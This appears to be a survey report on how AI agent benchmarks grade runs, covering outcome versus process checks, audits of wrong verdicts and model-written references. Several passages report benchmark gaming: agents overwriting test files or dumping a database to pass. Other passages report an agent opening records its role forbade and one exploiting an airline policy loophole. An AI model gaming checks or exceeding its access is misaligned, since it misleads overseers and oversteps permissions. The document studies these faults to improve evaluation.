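The labelled documents are sufficient to answer the questions. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly when it received all the documents directly, and annotators confirmed that the documents also answer the rest. But the documents may not all be necessary, so an agent's recall can be well below 1 even if it found everything it needed.

The labels are also less reliable outside the collection the annotators worked with. When Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million unlabelled web documents, the proportion of all labelled evidence that their best search tool returned in its top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Some of the new documents may contain good evidence, which the scoring counts as irrelevant. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy with that tool also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so many of the new documents were probably distractions.

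*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses the labels to remove every supporting document from the collection and see what an agent does without the evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses only BrowseComp-Plus because it found no other public benchmark of this kind with document labels for each question. For *RIVO* (2026), four doctoral students verified additional evidence documents, so even a frozen collection may need more annotation.

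### Reconstructing the evidence after the run

Recall of labelled documents shows which documents an agent found, but not how it used them. Sang and colleagues therefore build a graph after each run. The nodes are the question, the agent's search queries, its final answer, and a single node for prior knowledge, which covers anything the model used without a source. A link to a later query or to the answer shows where its content came from. Other links mark searches made in response to an earlier failure. A program extracts the queries, and a language model then identifies which earlier results each query and each part of the answer relied on.

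To test the method, two annotators independently built graphs for 100 runs containing 4,109 queries, and five of the researchers settled the disputed links. On average, 89.5% of the links in an automatic graph were also in the human one, and the automatic graph contained 85.2% of the human links. A model asked to produce the whole graph in one step found only 3.9% of the human links in a test on 50 runs.

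The annotators' disagreements show that it can be hard to tell which evidence an agent used, even with the full record. Several earlier searches may have mentioned the same person, and the annotators had to choose the one that supplied the detail the agent used next. In one run, a query included the year 2012, and the annotators had to decide whether the agent had read it or calculated it. They counted calculated years as prior knowledge.

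The graphs yield three measures, which depend on the type of question. The first is the structure of the evidence, which should lead directly to the answer if each clue can be checked separately, and form a chain if one clue has to be solved before the next makes sense. The second is how many of the question's requirements appear in the searches that support the answer, and the third is how far that support relies on prior knowledge. On the expense claim, such a graph would expose run C by showing that its limit came from prior knowledge.

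Sang and colleagues add up the three measures to get one score, which they calculated for 1,350 runs by five agents. On average across the agents, a correct run scored higher than an incorrect run by the same agent 84% to 86% of the time, depending on the set of questions. When the researchers counted runs that reached a pass mark as correct, they were right about 77.6% of the runs, compared with 73.8% for a language model that read the whole record. But they tuned the pass mark for each agent on other questions, an advantage the language model didn't have.

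Sang and colleagues audited 100 cases where the process score disagreed with the correctness of the answer. These cases matter because a score that always agreed would add nothing to a check of the answer. In 68 of them, the score was high but the answer was wrong. One agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and his group Silk Sonic, then kept gathering material about them even though some of it contradicted the question. Its score was high because its searches were well organized and used the question's requirements, but the score doesn't measure whether the candidate answer meets those requirements.

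In the other 32 cases, the score was low but the answer was right. Some agents had run many nearly identical searches, and a smaller group had relied on prior knowledge that happened to be correct. A developer would want the lucky guesses to score low. It is less clear that the repeated searches deserved low scores, since some may have been sensible checks. The researchers deliberately selected disagreements, so the 68 and 32 are not general error rates.

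All of these questions have definite answers. Sang and colleagues leave open-ended tasks untested because they may have no fixed structure of support to score against. In the dinner-limit example, an annotator could still use a graph to see that the agent took its inflation figure from memory, but would have to judge whether the agent needed to consider inflation at all.

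## How often does a reference pass bad work or fail good work?

A grader produces a false negative when it fails a run an expert would pass, and a false positive when it passes a run an expert would fail. We should expect both on open-ended tasks, where experts disagree about what the reference should contain. But researchers have also found many wrong verdicts on tasks with a few tools and a definite end state.

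### The case for grading only the outcome

Some developers avoid grading the path mainly because of false negatives. Anthropic's guide calls it "too rigid" to check that an agent made a set sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee. The guide says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. It also describes a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench where Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and a better solution for the customer, but failed the test as written.

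τ²-Bench mostly compares the final database with an expected one, so the run probably failed because the designers had not foreseen its outcome, not because it departed from a fixed sequence. The run also may not have deserved to pass. The customer would be pleased, but an airline may not want its agent to exploit gaps in its policy.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend a strict check that the agent made a particular call when a task is simple and has one best solution. In their example, an agent asked about today's weather must have searched the web, since an answer from memory would be a guess. For complex tasks, they advise against enforcing a rigid sequence and suggest a looser check, such as having a language model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. This check still covers the steps, so their advice is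 closer to flexible process grading than to ignoring the process.

In *WorkBench*, Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) took the outcome-only position further. Their benchmark has 690 office tasks and five simulated databases, and an agent may take any path that leaves the databases in the expected state. In one task, the user wants a new item on the "Front end" board. The agent first writes "Front End", gets an error message, corrects the name and succeeds. A grader that compared the agent's calls with a reference might fail this run because of the extra call.

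The method relies on each task having only one correct outcome, as Styles and colleagues say theirs do. An agent can also pass by a lucky guess. In their opening example, the agent should email Sarah to arrange a catch-up if the user hasn't met her in the last week. The last meeting was eight days ago, so an agent that sent the email without opening the calendar would pass, as run C does on the expense claim.

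Extra or missing reads seldom affect the outcome on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counted three models' reads and writes on τ-bench and compared them with a reference. Each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the set of tasks, while each extra or missing read cut them by only 1% to 19%. However, τ-bench decides success mainly from the final database, which a read can't change directly, so this result can't show whether the agent had good grounds for its writes.

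### An audit of 496 verdicts

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four benchmarks with those of human experts. The researchers ran one model on each benchmark. Three experts then reviewed the full record of every run, judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective, and resolved their disagreements.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Model tested | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
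|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Compares the final database and looks for required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A language model compares the answer with claims written by experts | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | A program compares calls, results and state with a reference | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model judges the run by criteria it has generated | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
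| Total | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The two benchmarks that rely mainly on programs misjudged 16% of runs, and the two that rely on language models misjudged 22%. Replacing a rigid program with a language model therefore doesn't eliminate wrong verdicts.

The overall rate of 18.5% applies to these four benchmarks and these two models. Another model might find different unforeseen routes, or phrase its answers in a way that avoids a faulty check. The experts' verdicts are also uncertain. The review took 89 hours in total, or about 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes per run on average. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed before discussing their verdicts.

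They looked more closely at 50 multi-turn conversations from BFCL. The checker failed 25 of them. In five of these, the agent made no call in a turn that required one. In the other 20, the final state differed from the reference state. Some of those 20 were genuine failures, such as an omitted action. In others, the difference was a punctuation mark or a detail irrelevant to the request, or the checker stopped before the agent could correct a mistake. They don't report how many of the 20 were genuine failures.

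Eight of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench were false negatives and three were false positives. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the total, so Kimi-K2.6's score was only about 4.5 points too low. A developer comparing models might accept that error, but one who uses each verdict as a training reward, or reads the failed runs to find out what to fix, would be misled by all 11 wrong verdicts.

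### A correct answer that failed

In one τ²-Bench run, the user asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. (The audit lists this task under retail, although it concerns an airline.) The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The grader failed the run because the final response didn't contain the characters "1628". According to Vaghasiya and colleagues, the reference total of $1,628 wrongly includes reservations that the user wanted to cancel.

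The agent made all five expected calls, and the final database was correct. Grading against a list of required calls would therefore have passed this run, but the check of the final answer failed it. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier corrected an airline task involving one of the same reservations, because its reference upgraded the ticket to the wrong cabin. If that was the same task, its annotators made two separate mistakes.

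### Passing by doing nothing

In another run, the user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The expected final database was the same as the starting one, and no other check required a return, so the run passed.

A list of required calls would have caught this only if the annotator had included the return. The expected database contained no return, so the annotator may not have thought one was due. Experts could also disagree about this case. In a similar retail task, Cuadron and colleagues removed a return from the reference because an agent should not take irreversible actions when handing the user over to a human.

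The problem is clearer when a request is deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, because those tasks were supposed to leave the database unchanged. WorkBench may have the same weakness, since 18% of its tasks require no change.

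Checking the reply would catch an agent that says nothing but miss one that refuses every request. A careful agent looks up the ticket and reads the rules before it refuses, but its reply and the final database may be identical to those of an agent that did neither, so only the reads distinguish the two. SafeActBench requires an agent to investigate before it declines to act.

### Twenty-three scores for the same agent

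LiveMCPBench, which gives agents access to many services through MCP, had the highest error rate in the audit. Its scores also vary between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

The default scorer calls a language model twice for each task. The first call generates a list of key points from the task text, and the second judges the run against that list. The scorer generates new key points each time, so it may require the agent to save its results to a file in one run and not in the next. These tasks also have human-written steps, but the scorer uses them only if the first call fails. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one the benchmark's designers recommend.

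The spread can't all be attributed to the scorer, because the agent also behaved differently each time. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score the same recorded runs repeatedly, both with fixed criteria and with regenerated ones. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe this test but didn't carry it out.

The standard deviation is a better guide than the spread, which tends to grow as the number of reruns increases. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be:

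√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The spread in scores between runs would be lower if most tasks reliably passed or reliably failed, so the observed 5.4 points suggest that the verdicts on many tasks changed from run to run, although a service that was unavailable for a whole run could have contributed. On average, two single runs of the same agent would differ by about six points. A developer who compared two models on one run each could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference.

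MCP-Atlas, whose judge works from a fixed list of claims, had less than half the error rate of LiveMCPBench with the same agent model. This is a reason to write a reference in advance, but the tasks and judges also differ, so the fixed list may explain only part of the gap.

### The auditors' own grader

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a benchmark of their own, Tool-Veritas, which checks facts with a program wherever possible. After each turn, the program tests a set of conditions on the environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event. All the required conditions must hold:

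*C* = *g*<sub>1</sub> × *g*<sub>2</sub> × … × *g*<sub>*m*</sub>

Each *g* is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes *C* zero. A language model then judges only what a program can't easily check, such as whether the agent communicated clearly. It can't overrule a failed condition. An agent may correct a failed call within a limited number of attempts, and the benchmark records success after a correction separately from success on the first attempt.

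In a test with six models and 70 tasks, Tool-Veritas matched expert verdicts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). All 19 errors were false negatives.

| Model | Runs passed by Tool-Veritas | Runs passed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

The errors affected some models more than others. The experts passed the same number of runs by Sonnet and MiniMax-M3, but their Tool-Veritas scores differed by four tasks. Tool-Veritas also failed six correct runs by GPT-4o mini.

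The absence of false positives is encouraging, but the experts failed only 55 of the 420 runs, so there were few bad runs for the grader to pass by mistake. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with the experts 87% of the time, about as often as MCP-Atlas did in the audit. This makes it hard to compare agreement rates across benchmarks with different shares of good runs.

The researchers also have an interest in the result, since they designed Tool-Veritas and compared it with its competitors. The audit used one model for each of the other benchmarks, while this test used six models on different tasks. Designers who know how they will grade can choose tasks whose outcomes are easy to check. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge the differences in tasks and models, and present the result as support for the design rather than as a controlled ranking of benchmarks.

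### Outcome checks fail too

Outcome-only grading would be more attractive if outcome checks were clearly more reliable than lists of calls. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks, most of which grade the outcome. Seven had faults in how they decided whether a task was complete. Seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requirements. Some of the effects were large:

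- In SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything.
- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors with random numbers but never varies the shape of the input. It overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer. Websites changed after its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.
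- In a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database, because the grader only looked for certain text somewhere in the answer.

The last fault is the opposite of the one in the $708 case. A search for fixed text can reject a correct answer, and it can also accept a useless one that contains the text.

Checks can also be too strict about form. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks. In one of them, the instructions specified PostgreSQL, but the tests required a different database language, Spark SQL.

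Some faults are difficult to correct. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) revised a benchmark in which agents build tables of data. The researchers made the comparison more tolerant of different ways to write percentages, decimals and true-or-false values. They also found 30 columns whose expected values seemed wrong, but experts who tried to work out the right interpretation agreed with one another only 57.8% of the time. They removed those columns, which made up 1.2% of the total.

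### Wrong references in τ-bench

An agent that follows the stated policy would fail some τ-bench tasks because their references violate it. In one retail task, the reference exchanges an item for the identical item, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In one airline task, the reference sends a customer with a delayed flight a $150 certificate, which the policy allows only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

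They corrected the references and clarified the instructions, then tested three models on both versions.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last to first on the airline tasks, although the original gap between the three models was only about three tasks out of 50. Some of the improvement must come from the clearer instructions, because the original instructions for 31 of the 50 tasks left out details, such as which of two credit cards to use.

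Princeton University warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. The highest success rate is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the remaining 26, which Princeton lists separately, though the excluded tasks may also have been harder. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, included corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others in a later release, *𝜏³-Bench*. Faulty references can be repaired once somebody reads the runs, but developers had been comparing models on these tasks for well over a year before these corrections.

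### Is the reference wrong, or only the matching?

Better matching may help when the grader rejects a sequence of actions as good as the one the annotator listed, but no matching method will help when the annotator listed the wrong action. Of the 42 corrected references that Cuadron and colleagues describe, 16 now accept several sequences of actions where the original had one. For example, an agent may cancel two orders in either sequence, or give either of two acceptable reasons for a cancellation. Most of the other 26 had wrong, missing or unnecessary actions, or wrong arguments. Many of those errors would also make an outcome check wrong, because carrying out the wrong action leads to the wrong expected state.

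*DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes graders that rely on a single reference path for penalizing legitimate exploration. *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of grading tools, lets an annotator list several valid routes and scores the run against the one it fits best. If the annotator added run D's script as a second route for the expense claim, runs A and D would both get full marks.

*AuditKIT* also pairs calls more carefully, by looking for the pairing that matches the most calls. Suppose a reference requires the agent to read the receipt and any other file in the claim folder, but the second entry says only "read a file". An agent reads the receipt and then the spreadsheet. A program that takes the first match it finds may pair the receipt with "read a file", which leaves only the spreadsheet for "read the receipt", and those don't match. *AuditKIT* pairs the receipt with "read the receipt" and the spreadsheet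 with "read a file".

Better matching can help a call-based grader apply its annotations accurately, as it does in Gaia2's verifier. But a grader can also be made too generous. *AuditKIT* calls its best-route score optimistic because the program picks the route using the finished run, and warns that the score measures fit with a reference rather than success.

Partial credit for the path can also overstate how well agents perform. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests work with maps and geographic data, agents carried out 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. The path scores ranked the models in much the same order as the outcome scores, so they were useful for comparison, but a developer who read them as success rates would have greatly overestimated how often the agents succeeded. *GISAgentBench* therefore grades the output and reports closeness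 to the reference path only as a diagnostic.

The audit can't show how often a process grader is right to reject a successful run, because its experts judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective. By that standard, all four expense-claim runs would probably pass. Failing run C for not reading the policy would then count as a false negative, although the finance manager might well agree with that decision. Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest reporting tool-call correctness, task completion and outcome verification separately. Run C could then fail the first and pass the other two, but experts would have to judge the tool calls separately to check the first result.

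## Can the process be graded without a hand-written reference?

Hand-written references take hours of expert work and still contain mistakes, so researchers have looked for ways to grade a run without having people list the required calls or facts. AgentLens merges runs that have passed, and M³-Bench has a model prune successful ones, but both depend on those runs covering the good routes. Other methods have a model judge each step, replace the list of steps with rules about evidence, or have a model write the reference.

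### Judging each step by what the agent already knew

TRACE, the method proposed in *Beyond the Final Answer*, needs no reference for the agent's route. A program copies every call, with its arguments and result, into an "evidence bank" and leaves out the agent's own reasoning. A language model then uses the bank to score the run in three ways:

- Hallucination is the share of steps in which the agent's reasoning relies on something the bank did not yet contain. Facts from the model's memory count as hallucinations too, even if they are true.
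- Adaptivity is how often the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool turns out to be unavailable.
- Efficiency applies only to runs with the right answer. The judge picks out the smallest set of evidence from which the answer follows, and the score is

efficiency = pieces of evidence needed / pieces of evidence collected

On the expense claim, efficiency would match TAE-Bench's effective interaction rate, with 5/12 for run B and 1 for the others. But if run C's agent wrote "the policy allows dinners at this price", the judge should flag a hallucination, because nothing in the bank supports that. TRACE could therefore separate the good runs from the bad ones without a list of calls. However, if an agent guessed the limit without writing anything about it, the judge would have no statement to check.

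The judge's instructions are also more lenient than the formula, because under them evidence is inefficient only if it is completely irrelevant to the task. A second reading of the receipt is relevant, so a judge that followed the instructions literally would not penalize run B's repeated reads.

The bank contains only what the agent's tools returned, so if text recognition misread the receipt, the judge would accept the wrong total. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that can use tools to gather missing evidence themselves.

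### A test set of damaged runs

Measuring TRACE's accuracy required runs with known faults. GPT-4o created these by altering correct runs from GTA, a set of tasks in which agents use tools to answer questions, often about images. In some runs, it added a repeated call to double-check a result, or made the agent misread a beer's brand as Heineken when the tool had returned Magna. In others, it inserted a call to an unavailable tool, followed by a recovery.

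The resulting set, Meta-GTA, has 761 runs: 168 clean, 171 with inefficient steps, 251 with hallucinations and 171 with an unavailable tool. Three models vetted every run, and a person checked a sample of their verdicts and agreed with 98.79% of them. A second set, Meta-m&m's, has 374 clean runs and 361 inefficient ones.

The table shows how accurately five models judged efficiency, first from the full record and then from the evidence bank.

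| Judge | Meta-GTA, full record | Meta-GTA, evidence bank | Meta-m&m's, full record | Meta-m&m's, evidence bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 94.6% | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 94.2% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| o3-mini | 90.2% | 94.1% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 70.5% | 44.6% | 64.1% |

The Meta-GTA figures look better than they are, because they count correct labels for individual steps and most steps are fine. Suppose the 171 inefficient runs had five steps each, one of them wasteful. A judge that never objected to anything would then score

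1 − (171/761) × (1/5) = 95.5%

which is higher than any judge in the table. The adaptivity scores, which reach 99.6%, have a similar weakness. GPT-4o had instructions to follow each failed call with a successful recovery, so a judge that always answered "adaptive" would do very well.

Meta-m&m's is a better test of efficiency. About half of its runs contain waste, and the judge must give the exact number of wasteful steps, so a judge that always reported zero would score only 51%. The four larger models scored between 86% and 89% with the evidence bank, which is good evidence that they can find inserted waste. But the bank improved their scores by less than two points. These runs contain no written reasoning, so there was probably little for the bank to filter out.

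*EVIDENT* (2026) separately supports extracting evidence first, based on tests of agents that operate apps through the screen. Its judges agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time when given extracted evidence, and 58% to 72% when given raw screenshots. Some disagreements remained about what counts as sufficient evidence. In one case, a human annotator and a GPT judge accepted an answer based on search results, while judges based on Qwen and Gemini required the agent to open the city's alerts page.

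### Does the judge accept more than one route?

TRACE also reports a comparison with PIPA, an earlier method that scores whether each step is consistent with the state of the task so far. The test used only clean, efficient runs that make the same calls in different orders, so a good grader should score all of them close to 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE averaged 98.7 with a standard deviation of 1.3, while PIPA averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0. PIPA's scores fell when the agent had to handle several input files in parallel.

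This shows that TRACE rarely penalizes a harmless change of order. However, a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score on this test, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to PIPA, which was not designed to measure efficiency. The routes also contain the same calls, so the test doesn't show how TRACE would treat something like run D's script.

TRACE distinguished between some real agents that had similar accuracy. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both scored about 53% on GTA, but GPT-4.1 found a sensible alternative to an unavailable tool 81% of the time and o3-mini only 63%. The scores also depend on the judge. Four judges gave the same Llama 3.1 8B runs average efficiencies from 0.46 to 0.74. And an agent can avoid hallucinations by giving up. Mistral 7B had almost none, but its overall accuracy was only 1.5%.

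### Rules about evidence instead of routes

A designer can also specify which evidence an agent may use and must find, without specifying how to find it. The test described earlier, in which an agent had to search for an incident review before reporting that nobody had written one, works this way. The designer supplies a log of events, a list of who may open which records, and a description of which events cause which others. A program derives the correct answers from these and checks every search and opened record. The scoring uses no language model.

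DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96 such questions about a simulated company with nine software systems and 22,530 logged events. Three of its failures show what the rules can detect:

- Asked whether a colleague had created a certain page, the agent said no without opening the page that proved otherwise.
- Asked whether an employee in human resources could have known about a design discussion, it opened meeting transcripts that the employee's role did not allow. It concluded that she could have known because she had attended another meeting with the same people. The program recorded seven access violations.
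- Asked whether a summary would have been written without an earlier incident, it opened the incident ticket but not the chat thread listed there, which connected the two. It then reported no causal link.

Questions also have a cut-off date, and later records don't count as evidence.

The score combines the answer and the process, then applies a penalty for violations:

score = (*w*<sub>a</sub> × answer + *w*<sub>t</sub> × process) × (1 − *v*)²

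Here *w*<sub>a</sub> and *w*<sub>t</sub> are weights that add up to 1, and *v* is the share of calls that break an access or time rule. An agent that breaks a rule in a quarter of its calls keeps 56% of its score.

Two language models given only the first question and the agent's reply rated the reply 0.9 and 0.85. The reply was wrong, but comparing it with the answer key would have caught that, so the high ratings are weak evidence for checking the process. The other two answers were also wrong, so for these runs the rules mainly help explain the failures.

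The rules matter more when an agent guesses correctly, which is easy on some of these questions. On questions about missing events, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers scored 0.49 without access to any records and 0.36 with access.

For the expense claim, one rule would catch run C: the agent must open the policy in force on the date of the dinner before it records a decision. Runs A and B would pass, and so would run D if its script could open files only through the monitored system. The rule would not penalize run B's waste.

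The designer writes the rules once for an environment and can generate many questions from them. Starter sets of rules for five common kinds of agent reduce the work further, although there are no figures for how many hours the work takes. In a real company, checking that the event log and permissions are correct may take more work than writing the rules, whereas a simulation guarantees that they are correct. Nobody has compared the resulting verdicts with those of human experts.

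### When a model writes the tasks and answers

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a model for much of the writing in *EmbodiedExploreGym*. Their benchmark tests agents that explore 3D scenes such as a hospital, a museum and a supermarket. In a typical task, the agent gets inspection instructions from one character, examines the objects, and reports to another.

More than ten people explored the scenes and marked useful locations. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra then followed a fixed procedure for each type of task. It chose a starting point and a goal, planned the clues connecting them, wrote the instructions and dialogue, recorded the correct facts, and filled in the settings of a scoring program. The researchers compared these tasks with the scenes and with trial runs, and considered whether other routes were possible. They kept 307 of the 839 candidates, some after corrections.

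People, not the model, wrote the annotations for grading partial progress. They divided each task into subtasks, 4.7 on average, and specified the evidence for each. Two reviewers then checked the results. A subtask describes an outcome, such as obtaining information from the right character, so the agent can reach it by any route. The method saves less human work than it might seem, because people still marked the scenes, reviewed the tasks and wrote about 1,450 subtasks.

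These annotations show a difference that isn't visible in the success rate alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed more of the subtasks than GPT-6 Astra (75.1% versus 70.3%) but fewer whole tasks (58.3% versus 60.3%).

### What if the annotator and the agent make the same mistake?

GPT-6 Astra wrote the tasks and was also one of the 12 models tested. Suppose that while annotating, it misread the expense policy and recorded a limit of €40, so the reference required a refusal. If it made the same mistake when tested, it would pass, while an agent that correctly approved the dinner would fail.

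If the reference is wrong in a share *e* of tasks, the measured success rate is

measured rate = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *r*

where *p* is the agent's success rate on tasks with a correct reference, and *r* is how often it repeats the annotator's mistake on the others. Suppose 12 of the 307 references were wrong and Astra repeated half of those mistakes. It would gain six undeserved passes, and six tasks is exactly the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked one place higher.

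*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Five of the 12 models that Ji and colleagues tested, including Astra, come from OpenAI, so an error in Astra's references could raise the scores of several of them.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) finds that translation benchmarks written by a model favour that model, sometimes enough to change the rankings. The bias is larger when the same model also judges the answers. But *Silencer* (2025) finds that some models do worse than they should on model-written benchmarks, so the direction of the bias isn't always predictable.

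Astra ranked fourth, so it had no overwhelming advantage. A different model, Qwen3.8-Max, judged the written reports, which probably reduces the risk of bias towards Astra, although Qwen3.8-Max was also tested. The human reviews should have removed many errors. To measure what remains, somebody would need to write independent references for a sample of tasks and see whether the rankings change.

Asking more models to check the references helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

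*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With *n* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.21, this gives about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. If the three models that vetted Meta-GTA had the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about two independent models. Using another kind of automated judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialized "decision models" and finds that their errors are correlated too.

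### A plan that a model writes before each run

*DynSTEER* goes further and has a model write the reference for the process itself. Before the agent starts, Qwen3-Max reads the task and the tool descriptions and drafts six milestone graphs. A program rejects graphs that contain unknown tools or circular dependencies. It keeps a milestone only if more than half of the remaining graphs include it, which means at least four if all six are valid. The graph also lists forbidden actions.

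The grader then follows the agent's progress through this graph. An action can reach a milestone only if the agent has already reached the milestones that one depends on. Each time the agent reaches a milestone, the grader examines the stage that led up to it. In the expense claim, the stage for the recorded decision would include all three reads, and the stage for the notification would include only what happened after the decision.

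The grader can score a stage on up to seven qualities, including efficiency, safety and recovery from errors. If all is going well, a program does the scoring. If a quality scores poorly or the result is uncertain, a language model takes over, and serious problems get a separate, more thorough review. The grader needed roughly one judge call for every five to fifteen of the agent's steps.

The weights also change after each stage:

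new weight ∝ old weight × *e*<sup>(1 − *s*) + *u*</sup>

Here *s* is the score for a quality and *u* is the judge's uncertainty about it, both between 0 and 1. Suppose safety and efficiency have equal weights and score 0.9 and 0.3, with no uncertainty. Their new weights are 35% and 65%. If the agent gets the same two scores in the next stage, its overall score for that stage will be 0.51 instead of 0.60. Repeated weaknesses therefore lower the score more, but two agents that perform a stage equally well may get different scores because of their earlier stages.

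In run C, the agent never reaches the policy milestone, so its decision and notification would get no credit. This works only if the policy appears in enough of the drafts. Run D would probably score lower still, because its script would match none of the milestones for reads, as with ToolSandbox's own milestones.

On ToolSandbox, where experts had written milestones, the compiled graphs were fairly accurate. Their tool operations matched the experts' with a harmonic mean of precision and recall of 82.9%. However, the graphs contained only 75.3% of the actions the experts had forbidden.

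### Stopping a run before it fails

DynSTEER also stops a run if the agent takes a forbidden action, scores too low on a stage, or makes no progress for too long. Stopping early would have saved 17.7% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox. The researchers calculated this from recorded runs and did not interrupt any live ones.

Stopping early saves money only if the run was going to fail. In one published case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to set a reminder and made four faulty calls, including one to an invalid alarm tool, before it found the right tool. ToolSandbox's own grader gave the run full marks, but DynSTEER would have stopped it for a low stage score. The researchers do not report how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded, so part of the saving may come from stopping good runs.

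The main result is that DynSTEER separates models more clearly than a grader that scores the whole run at once. The measure of separation, which reflects how far apart the models' average scores are, rose from 0.027 to 0.050 on ToolSandbox. In a smaller test, it was 0.053 with early stopping, 0.029 without it, and 0.023 for the whole-run grader, so most of the improvement came from stopping runs early. But a larger spread doesn't mean the scores are more accurate, and any mistaken stops may have contributed to it.

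Qwen3-Max wrote the graphs, judged the stages and was one of the four models tested. There is no obvious sign that this biased the results in its favour. On ToolSandbox, DynSTEER stopped more than a quarter of Qwen3-Max's runs, the highest share of the four models, and ranked it last.

### What people still have to supply

| Method | Human work that remains | What can be repeated exactly | Evidence of accuracy |
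|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Correct final answers | Building the evidence bank, but not the judge's verdicts | 86% to 89% for larger models on Meta-m&m's, with inserted faults |
| Rules about evidence | Event log, permissions and causal links | All of the scoring | Case studies, but no comparison with expert verdicts |
| EmbodiedExploreGym | Marked scenes, task reviews and subtasks | Checks of positions and interactions, but not the judging of reports | Human review of the tasks and subtasks, but no error rate for the scores |
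| DynSTEER | Task descriptions, tool descriptions and thresholds | Checks by the program once the graph is fixed, but not the model's judgments | 82.9% match with expert tool operations, but no comparison of scores with expert verdicts |

The rules are the easiest to reproduce, but a wrong rule will fail the same good run every time. TRACE and DynSTEER need the least human work per task, but their accuracy on ordinary runs is the least certain. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating how accurate the judges are, and which mistakes they share, from a small set of trusted examples. For an agent that handles expense claims, experts could label a sample of real runs that includes lucky guesses and unexpected shortcuts, where the methods are most likely to disagree.
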